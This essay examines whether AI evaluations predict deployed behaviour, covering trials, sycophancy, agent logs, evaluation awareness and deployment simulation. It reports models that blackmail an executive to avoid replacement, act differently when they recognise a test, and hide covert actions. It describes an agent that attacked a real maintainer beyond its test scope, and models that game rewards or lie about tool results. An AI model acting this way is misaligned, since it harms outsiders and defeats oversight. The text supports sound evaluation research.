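No serious harm in the trial was traceable to the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and report calculations suggesting that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

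Trials like this one avoid much of the guesswork about whether results carry over, because they measure what people do with a system where they would normally use it. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, and that developers may update the model during the trial. Something similar to the first problem happened in Kenya, when a software error briefly gave the assistant to some officers who were not supposed to have it.

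### The same advice for different people

An answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. The December 2025 study *Safe for Whom?* tried to measure how much a safety score changes when the scorer knows who is asking. The researchers put common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a particular person, whose profile included details such as income, debts and illnesses. Health care and finance professionals wrote the profiles.

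The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user, and the same or slightly higher for people with few vulnerabilities. For highly vulnerable people, such as somebody who was poor, ill and isolated, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". A developer whose users mostly had few vulnerabilities could report an accurate average and still not know that the system's advice was risky for the rest.

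One could object that the scorer knew things the chatbot did not, so in a second experiment the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. They tried the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that 100 chatbot users per topic said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same. The score for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic scorer's rating.

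This study shows how much a test score depends on the imagined user, but it did not measure any harm in use. No human experts checked the scoring model's judgements, and only three profiles represented each level of vulnerability. The direction of the result was the same for all three chatbots and both subjects, but its size could easily differ with another scorer.

### An update that users liked

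On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company described its checks before release in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

- Its offline tests, which measured things such as mathematics, coding and general helpfulness, looked good.
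- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because the test results were good, and later called that the wrong decision. It thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the flattery by weakening the signal that had limited it.

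None of the four differences between test and use explains this failure well. In the trial, real users asked their own questions in the real product, using the version that OpenAI then released. The trial failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* discusses this kind of mistake under construct validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what researchers care about. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have reached the same wrong conclusion with more confidence, which is a problem for the fifth view.

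The expert testers' doubts were OpenAI's best warning, although nobody had quantified them. One case does not show that testers' impressions are generally reliable, and a company could release very little if it cancelled every release that seemed slightly off to someone.

### What agents do on the way to a score

Tests of agents usually record only whether the agent finished the task. The log, a record of every step the agent took, often shows that the score is misleading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects examples. Some agents scored too high because they found the answers online or altered the program that marked them, while others scored too low because a tool was broken or the marking was too strict. In one popular coding test, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed.

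The researchers looked most closely at a test in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff and deal with a simulated customer. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the marking contained errors. When they removed the flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8 percent to 40.0 percent across 13 agents.

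The test had therefore understated what the agents could do, but it also hid a weakness. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules, such as by requesting a refund that the policy did not allow. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. Real customers would soon learn to push, so an airline that chose between the two on score alone could lose a lot of money. The researchers inferred this effect of the difference in inputs and did not measure it at a real airline. The exact ratio is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 tasks.

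The logs are often too long for people to read, so researchers use language models to search them, and those models can make mistakes. The researchers argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than performing the task, and that people can check a sample of the results. Logs from its customers would be even more useful to the coding company than logs from its tests, because it could then look for the same behaviour in both.

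In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents involving its agents, including the breach of an Australian Medicare portal. To judge from these incidents how badly the tests had predicted the agents' behavior in use, one would need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out and whether any test before release had given them the opportunity to do the same thing. An incident does not contradict the result of a test that gave the agent no such opportunity.

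### When rankings hold but levels do not

Research on image recognition provides the best evidence that AI test results carry over. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They worried that ten years of work on the same pictures had produced programs that were good only at those pictures. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures for ImageNet, the best-known set, and 3 to 15 points lower for a smaller set, but the programs stayed in almost the same order. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found the same pattern for many more programs and kinds of new data, though with exceptions.

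Test scores can put systems in the right order even when every score is too high, as with laboratory and field effects in psychology. The right order is enough for a company to choose between two versions of its assistant, but not to decide whether the better one is safe to release. Both studies also compared one collection of test data with another, without any users, and measured ordinary accuracy instead of rare harms.

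Models may also rank differently when people use them. When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often (99.2 percent) and Command R+ least often (90.8 percent). In conversation with people, Command R+ mentioned one most often (73.2 percent), yet the people who had used it listed the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. The differences between the models are small and some may be due to chance, but these figures are no evidence that testing the models alone would have helped anyone choose the best one for the public.

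### Which cases get published

Published cases probably exaggerate how often AI tests fail to predict use, because a research team is more likely to get a prominent paper and newspaper coverage for finding a developer's figure badly wrong than for confirming it. The sepsis program became well known in this way, while the deterioration program, which performed as Epic had said, did not. Research on nudges had the opposite bias, because researchers mostly published their successes. AI developers also have good reason to publish their successes, so the two kinds of publication together cover the extremes and few of the ordinary cases.

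Some failures never come to light. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut down on chloride and, on its advice, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors could not see the conversation, and no system collects reports of such cases the way drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Bengio and colleagues report a similar problem with deliberate misuse, where many cases of people using AI for scams and blackmail have been documented but there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

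The review by Patel and colleagues is a partial remedy, because it includes every published check of one company's programs, whatever the result. It still leaves out hospitals that never checked, or that checked and did not publish. DellaVigna and Linos avoided this problem by obtaining the complete records of two government teams. A comparable record for AI would need several things:

1. Before each release, the developer writes down how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour in use, and among which users.
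2. After release, somebody measures the same behaviour in a random sample of real use, scored in the same way as in the test.
3. Somebody independent estimates how many cases the scoring misses.
4. The developer publishes every comparison, including the uneventful ones and those for versions that it withdrew.

OpenAI has begun comparing forecasts with later use, but one developer would take a long time to make enough releases to show how reliable such forecasts are. Suppose a company makes 20 releases, and in two of them misbehaviour is more than twice as common as forecast. The true rate of underestimates this large could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. With 20 in 200 releases, the range would narrow to about 6 to 15 percent. Developers would therefore have to pool their records, after first agreeing on what counts as misbehaviour.

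## Whether AI systems behave differently because they are being tested

A pooled record of forecasts would show how often test results fail to predict behaviour in use, but not why. One possible reason is that the test changes the behaviour it measures, and a larger sample does not correct for that. Suppose the coding assistant behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine in ten of the company's 520 prompts. Only its clean answers to the other 52 are evidence of how it behaves in use. By the rule of three, those answers are compatible with harmful output in up to about 6 percent of such requests. If the assistant recognised every prompt, the company would learn nothing about its behaviour in use, even from 520 million prompts.

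### The Hawthorne effect

The Hawthorne effect occurs when people change their behaviour because they know somebody is studying them. The name comes from the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where experimenters varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the version in many textbooks, output rose whenever the lighting changed, even when it dimmed, because the workers were responding to the attention.

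Researchers believed the data had been destroyed until the economists Steven Levitt and John List found them. In their 2011 reanalysis, they called the existing descriptions of remarkable patterns in the data "entirely fictional". The experimenters had changed the lighting on Sundays, and output was higher on the Monday after a change than on the Saturday before it. But output also rose on Mondays in weeks when the lighting had not changed. Levitt and List found only subtler signs of a possible effect.

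In 2014 McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne reviewed 19 studies designed to measure whether taking part in research changes behaviour. Most found some effect, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers could say little about how large it is or when to expect it.

The effect can be large in particular settings. Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically counted how often staff at a Canadian hospital used the hand-cleaning dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The staff knew what the auditor wanted and could easily do it, which was probably less true of factory workers whose lighting was changed.

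A machine can also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

### Three claims about awareness

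Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that somebody is testing it. Discussions of it often run together three claims:

1. A model can tell tests from use.
2. It says so in its reasoning.
3. It acts differently as a result.

The first and third claims were true of Volkswagen's cars, but the second was not. Each claim about a model needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can check the first claim by looking inside the model, which represents text as long lists of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose weights so that the score separates known test prompts from known deployment prompts, then try the probe on new ones. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that such probes worked on real test and deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model anyone can download.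 Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The distinction was clearer in larger models. This is the best supported of the three claims. However, a probe may be detecting only that test prompts are tidier than real ones, and a model may contain the information that separates them without using it.

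For the second claim, researchers read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and count how often it mentions a test. Training can raise this rate. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes alignment training that at least doubled it. In a different, larger training run, the rate rose from 2 percent early in training to 20.6 percent late in training.

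How often researchers find signs that a model knows it is being tested depends on which text they can see. Some companies publish only summaries of the chain of thought, and *Value Leakage* (2026) found more signs of awareness in the full text than in the summaries for Claude Opus 4.8. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning either in its reasoning.

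Testing the third claim requires comparing how a system behaves when it is aware of being tested and when it is not. This claim matters most to the coding company, because test results would still be accurate if the assistant recognised every test but behaved the same anyway.

### What happens when awareness changes

The best-known comparison comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it described the situation as real and 6.5 percent of the runs where it described it as a test.

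If the stated belief caused the whole difference, the company could use these figures to correct a test result. Suppose the model believes it is being tested in 80 percent of test runs and never in actual use. The test will then show blackmail in 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% = 16 percent of runs, but the rate in similar situations in use will be 55 percent. If the model believes it is being tested in only 5 percent of test runs, the test will show a rate of 53 percent, so awareness will hardly affect the result.

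But the model formed this belief through its own reasoning and was not assigned it by the researchers, so whatever led it to call the situation a test may also have made blackmail less likely. For example, in a run where the model examined the emails more critically, it could have become both more suspicious and more cautious.

Researchers can avoid this problem by directly changing how aware a model is that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did this in a 2025 study of covert behaviour, such as hiding information from users. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed reasoning about being in a test and less common when they introduced such reasoning. In the same study, they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to behave better, and its rate of covert actions had fallen from 13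 percent to 0.4 percent. Because that kind of training can also make models mention tests more often, some of the fall may have occurred because o3 recognised the test.

A simpler intervention is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* examines whether a model's own values bias its answers. In one task, the researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models they tried. They infer that hidden awareness of being tested probably did not cause the bias measured without the note, because a model that already took the prompt for a test would have had no reason to react to the note.

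That inference holds only if the model was already fairly sure it was being tested, since a note can still strengthen a weak suspicion. The note also said that the test was about behaviour, which alone could make a model more careful, much as seeing an auditor reminds hospital staff to clean their hands. Both experiments support the third claim in that models respond to a strong signal about testing, but they do not establish how much the weaker signals in an ordinary test affect its result.

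### The incident of July 2026

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to examine the second possibility.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how well agents could attack a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of these the agents took 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case,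 it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no real harm.

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" in its reasoning, as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked them only because it thought they were simulated, its behaviour might be weak evidence of what it would do to people it knew were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, as of August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

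AISI then tested this explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the method:

1. They took the record of the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had it condensed into a summary, as agents commonly do in long tasks to save space.
2. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.
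3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary, while a simulator invented the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications that the target was real, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. (AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so it could act on what the summary contained.

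This is good evidence against the simplest form of the rival explanation, that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the truth. It does not show what the model believed during the attack. When researchers asked after each turn whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support that. It often gave poor reasons, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All 15 kinds of invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues listed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

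They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it most likely comes from training that rewards finishing tasks. If they are right, pursuing the task partly caused the belief that the target was simulated, and a model could form that belief during real work too. OpenAI has found models treating real internal work as simulated, though in less than 1 percent of cases.

Other models behaved similarly in the replay. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued even when they said, in answer to a separate question, that the attack would harm real people. The wording of that question affects the result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

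The replay was itself a simulation, so a model could have recognised that and ignored the clarifications. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis for that reason, but thinks its findings about Mythos 5 are sound.

### Anthropic's assessment and the newer models

Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was published on the same day and reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic also replayed the record from a chosen point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. All four models were in a test, so being in a test cannot by itself explain the attack.

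According to XenoSpectrum, models that recognised the harm early attacked less often, but they almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. AISI's replay started when the malicious code was ready to submit, so the same 16 clarifications might have had more effect if the model had read them before it chose a target.

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider who was not part of its assignment. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and how often its reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated:

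| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | under 10% |

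GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because it nearly always concluded that nothing in the test was real. This explanation fits Mythos 5 much less well.

The low figures for the newer Anthropic models are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of conduct rather than skill) in only 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. The Anthropic models released later recognised the purpose much more often. The fall from 60 percent to 1 percent or less could therefore be due to better training, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the fall to training. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles to an attack,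 which may explain its figure of zero, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

### Three remedies and their limits

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, groups the remedies into three kinds. Testers can make tests more like deployment, developers can limit what models learn about tests in training, and testers can suppress awareness during a test.

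Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares two versions of one situation. In a typical test, a short paragraph tells the model that the company will soon replace it and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in a real office would have to find the news about its replacement in an email, among messages about lunch and a document on fire safety. Tests of the second kind are harder to recognise, but a more capable model may notice smaller signs that it is being tested. Testers also cannot safely make everything real. The AISI test had a real internet connection, and outsiders became targets. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concludes that responsible researchers may never be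 able to study the most dangerous behaviours under highly realistic conditions.

Models learn about tests partly from published test questions and articles about safety research. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations set up to tempt it. Developers could remove such material from training data. This might help even when a model's awareness is unstated. According to work cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge about evaluations may make models behave more safely without mentioning a test. But a model can still infer from a contrived prompt that it is being tested. Later training also consists largely of scored tasks, which may teach a model to look for the scorer.

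Testers can use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. They find the average difference between the model's internal activations on test prompts and on deployment prompts, then subtract it as the model runs. In a 2025 study, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda trained a model to add a particular kind of label to its code only when it recognised a test. Steering made the model write code as if it were in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test.

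Those researchers could use the labels to check whether steering had worked, but testers of an ordinary model have no such check. The steered model also differs slightly from the one customers will use. If it misbehaves more, that could be because it no longer recognises the test, or because steering has damaged something else, such as its caution. Testers can compare it with a model steered by the same amount in a random direction to see whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. They would still not know whether the direction they removed was involved in caution as well as in recognising tests.

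### Whether awareness makes tests weak evidence

Some evaluators discount reassuring results when a model seems aware that it is being tested. Apollo found no serious misalignment in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. The ICML survey argues more generally that, without remedies, such awareness compromises the conclusions people draw from evaluations.

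Other evidence gives less cause for concern. Most models in *Value Leakage* showed little or no clear sign of awareness that they were being tested in the ordinary version of the task. Uuk and colleagues graded the quality of evidence in 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems. They rated situational awareness, a broader property that includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the best study of it found evidence against it. The rating reflects the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability that the property exists, and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". It covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

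That makes the relaxed view reasonable for many older models, but a poor basis for trusting a clean result from a recent model that often recognises tests. Bad results deserve more trust than clean ones. AISI recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated, and events outside tests support this. For example, Anthropic (2026) cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a widely used programming library to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected from it.

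To measure the effect directly, the coding company could compare the same opportunity to misbehave in a test and in use. With its customers' consent, it could place a file of fake passwords in a random sample of their projects, where the assistant has no reason to open it. It could then give the assistant copies of those projects in the laboratory, steering it away from awareness in half of them. The possible results would mean different things:

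- If the assistant opens the file equally often in use and in the unsteered copies, the test has predicted this behaviour well.
- If it opens the file more often in use, and steering raises the laboratory rate to match, awareness is probably the cause.
- If it opens the file more often in use and steering makes no difference, the company should look for another difference between the laboratory and its customers.

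To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 percent in the laboratory from 2 percent in use, the company would need about 2,300 sessions in each group. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, it would need about 23,500. It would also have to keep records of the fake files out of the next model's training data, or that model might learn to recognise the files.

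## Forecasting behaviour in use by replaying real conversations

Planting fake password files tests for one kind of misbehaviour, which somebody has to think of in advance. A company that already has customers can test its next assistant more broadly by giving it the requests those customers made. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed old ChatGPT conversations to a new model, counted how often it misbehaved, and compared the count with its behaviour after release. They call this deployment simulation. It brings the context of use into the test, as people who hold the third view want, before anyone has used the new model.

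### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
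5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer asked the coding company's old assistant to repair a program, received an answer, and wrote back "still broken, try something else". The new assistant would receive all three messages and write the fourth. It would have to handle both a vague complaint and another model's failed repair, a combination few testers would think to write.

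To use the reweighting formula, the company had to decide which features of a task matter. Replaying avoids that decision, because a random sample of whole conversations contains every feature in roughly its real proportion, including features that nobody has noticed. Replaying still assumes that the new model's users will ask for much the same things as the old model's users, and that the new model will answer a replayed conversation as it would answer a live one.

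### Twenty behaviours and two rival forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations covered four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), so the researchers could forecast the behaviour of each of the last three from conversations with its predecessor. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hateful or sexual text, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both in the simulation and after release.

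A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than what the company could have guessed without it, so the researchers compared their forecast with two alternatives. One assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The other used an existing OpenAI test made up of real requests that earlier models had handled badly. Those requests are much harder than ordinary ones, so the researchers worked out how earlier models' scores on them had related to misbehaviour in use, and converted the new model's score accordingly. They could do this only for nine kinds of forbidden content.

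For GPT-5.4 they publicly registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast better than the assumption of no change.
- It would forecast better than the hard requests.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so the outcomes could not have shaped these forecasts, but the revised forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

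### Which behaviours became more common

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the hard requests correctly predicted 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of changes that large.

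The comparison looks closer in the full list of results that Williams and colleagues give:

| Change in the rate after release | Number of cases | Simulation right | Hard requests right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Three of the six mistakes made using the hard requests concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any on that test, so every comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as wrong. These ties show a real weakness in the test, since extremist content did become more or less common each time. But without those cases, the simulation's lead is 9 to 7. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

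### How close the rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 comparisons (20 behaviours in three releases). The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a company that expected 10 cases in 100,000 replies would typically see about 7 or 15.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a forecast that assumes no change between models. Some of the 20 behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gives the common ones higher rates will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

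The result of the registered test agreed with this, so the first hypothesis failed. The test scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the actual count, so large errors on common behaviours were penalised most. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

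A few behaviours account for most of that result. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
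| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. But it lost about as much accuracy on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, and OpenAI has since said that its grader for that behaviour is known to be less precise. An early version of the comparison also made the simulation look better than it should have, because somebody had copied GPT-5.2's fabrication rate as 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers found and corrected the mistake.

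Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when changes were large enough to matter, beating the assumption of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison slightly favours the simulation because it includes only cases where the assumption was wrong, and a company cannot know beforehand which cases those will be. But companies test a new model to find out what has changed, and a method that always predicts no change cannot warn them of anything.

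The second hypothesis received weak support. The simulation's forecasts beat those from the hard requests on 6 of 9 kinds of content, with a *p*-value of 0.047. The researchers had corrected an error in the hard-request estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmation. The forecasts registered before the release gave a *p*-value of 0.13.

So far, assuming that a new model will behave like the last one has worked about as well on average as simulating the new model, which gives some support to the presumption that results transfer. But that assumption started from rates measured among real users, and the coding company's 520 clean answers would not have provided such a record of use.

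### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something. OpenAI first saw this with GPT-5.1. It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting credit in training without doing what the developer wanted.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and 35.2 occurred, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied that the problem would nearly disappear. Instead, the rate roughly tripled. A needless browser call does little harm, but the same error in a forecast of deleted files would be serious. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

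Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the search for unlisted behaviours can work. The researchers ran the search on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. The search matters because a developer can easily lack a test for a behaviour that causes problems, as OpenAI did for flattery in April 2025. But calculator hacking is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it was there.

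For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. The limit of 3 in 100,000 comes from assuming that the search always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, but nobody has shown that it does. The search could miss a behaviour that looks like ordinary helpfulness, even if it appeared far more than ten times.

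### Separating the inputs from the surroundings

A forecast can fail because the new model's users ask for different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to it:

- The difference between GPT-5.4's real behaviour and its behaviour when replaying its own conversations is due to the surroundings, because the model and the requests are the same.
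- The difference between its behaviour on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's conversations, both replayed, is due to the inputs, because the model and the simulated surroundings are the same.

The two errors can cancel out. If poor surroundings halve a rate and a change in the requests doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by coincidence.

The surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that if the surroundings had been reproduced perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This surprised them, and it would surprise most people who worry that test prompts do not resemble real requests. They suspect the main cause was that the software they used to get replies from the model differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Calculator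 hacking involves misusing a browser, so it could plausibly depend on how the browser is connected.

This is an argument for matching the test to the deployment, though OpenAI changed the test, whereas people who hold the fourth view would change the deployment. It also shows how hard it is to tell by inspection whether a test matches the deployment closely enough. OpenAI built both systems and had good reason to make them alike, yet it learned how much the difference mattered only by comparing the simulation with real use.

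The inputs caused smaller errors, but they do change over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the product's instructions. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

OpenAI later adopted a way to reduce the error caused by imperfectly simulated surroundings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed the same kind of conversations to both the old model and the new one, then multiplied the old model's real rate of a behaviour by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old one's. If the simulation misses half of all cases for both models, the ratio is still right. For example, if the simulation finds 4 cases per 100,000 with the old model and 6 with the new one, and the old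 model's real rate is 8, the forecast for the new model is 12. The correction fails if the simulation misses a larger share of cases for one model than for the other.

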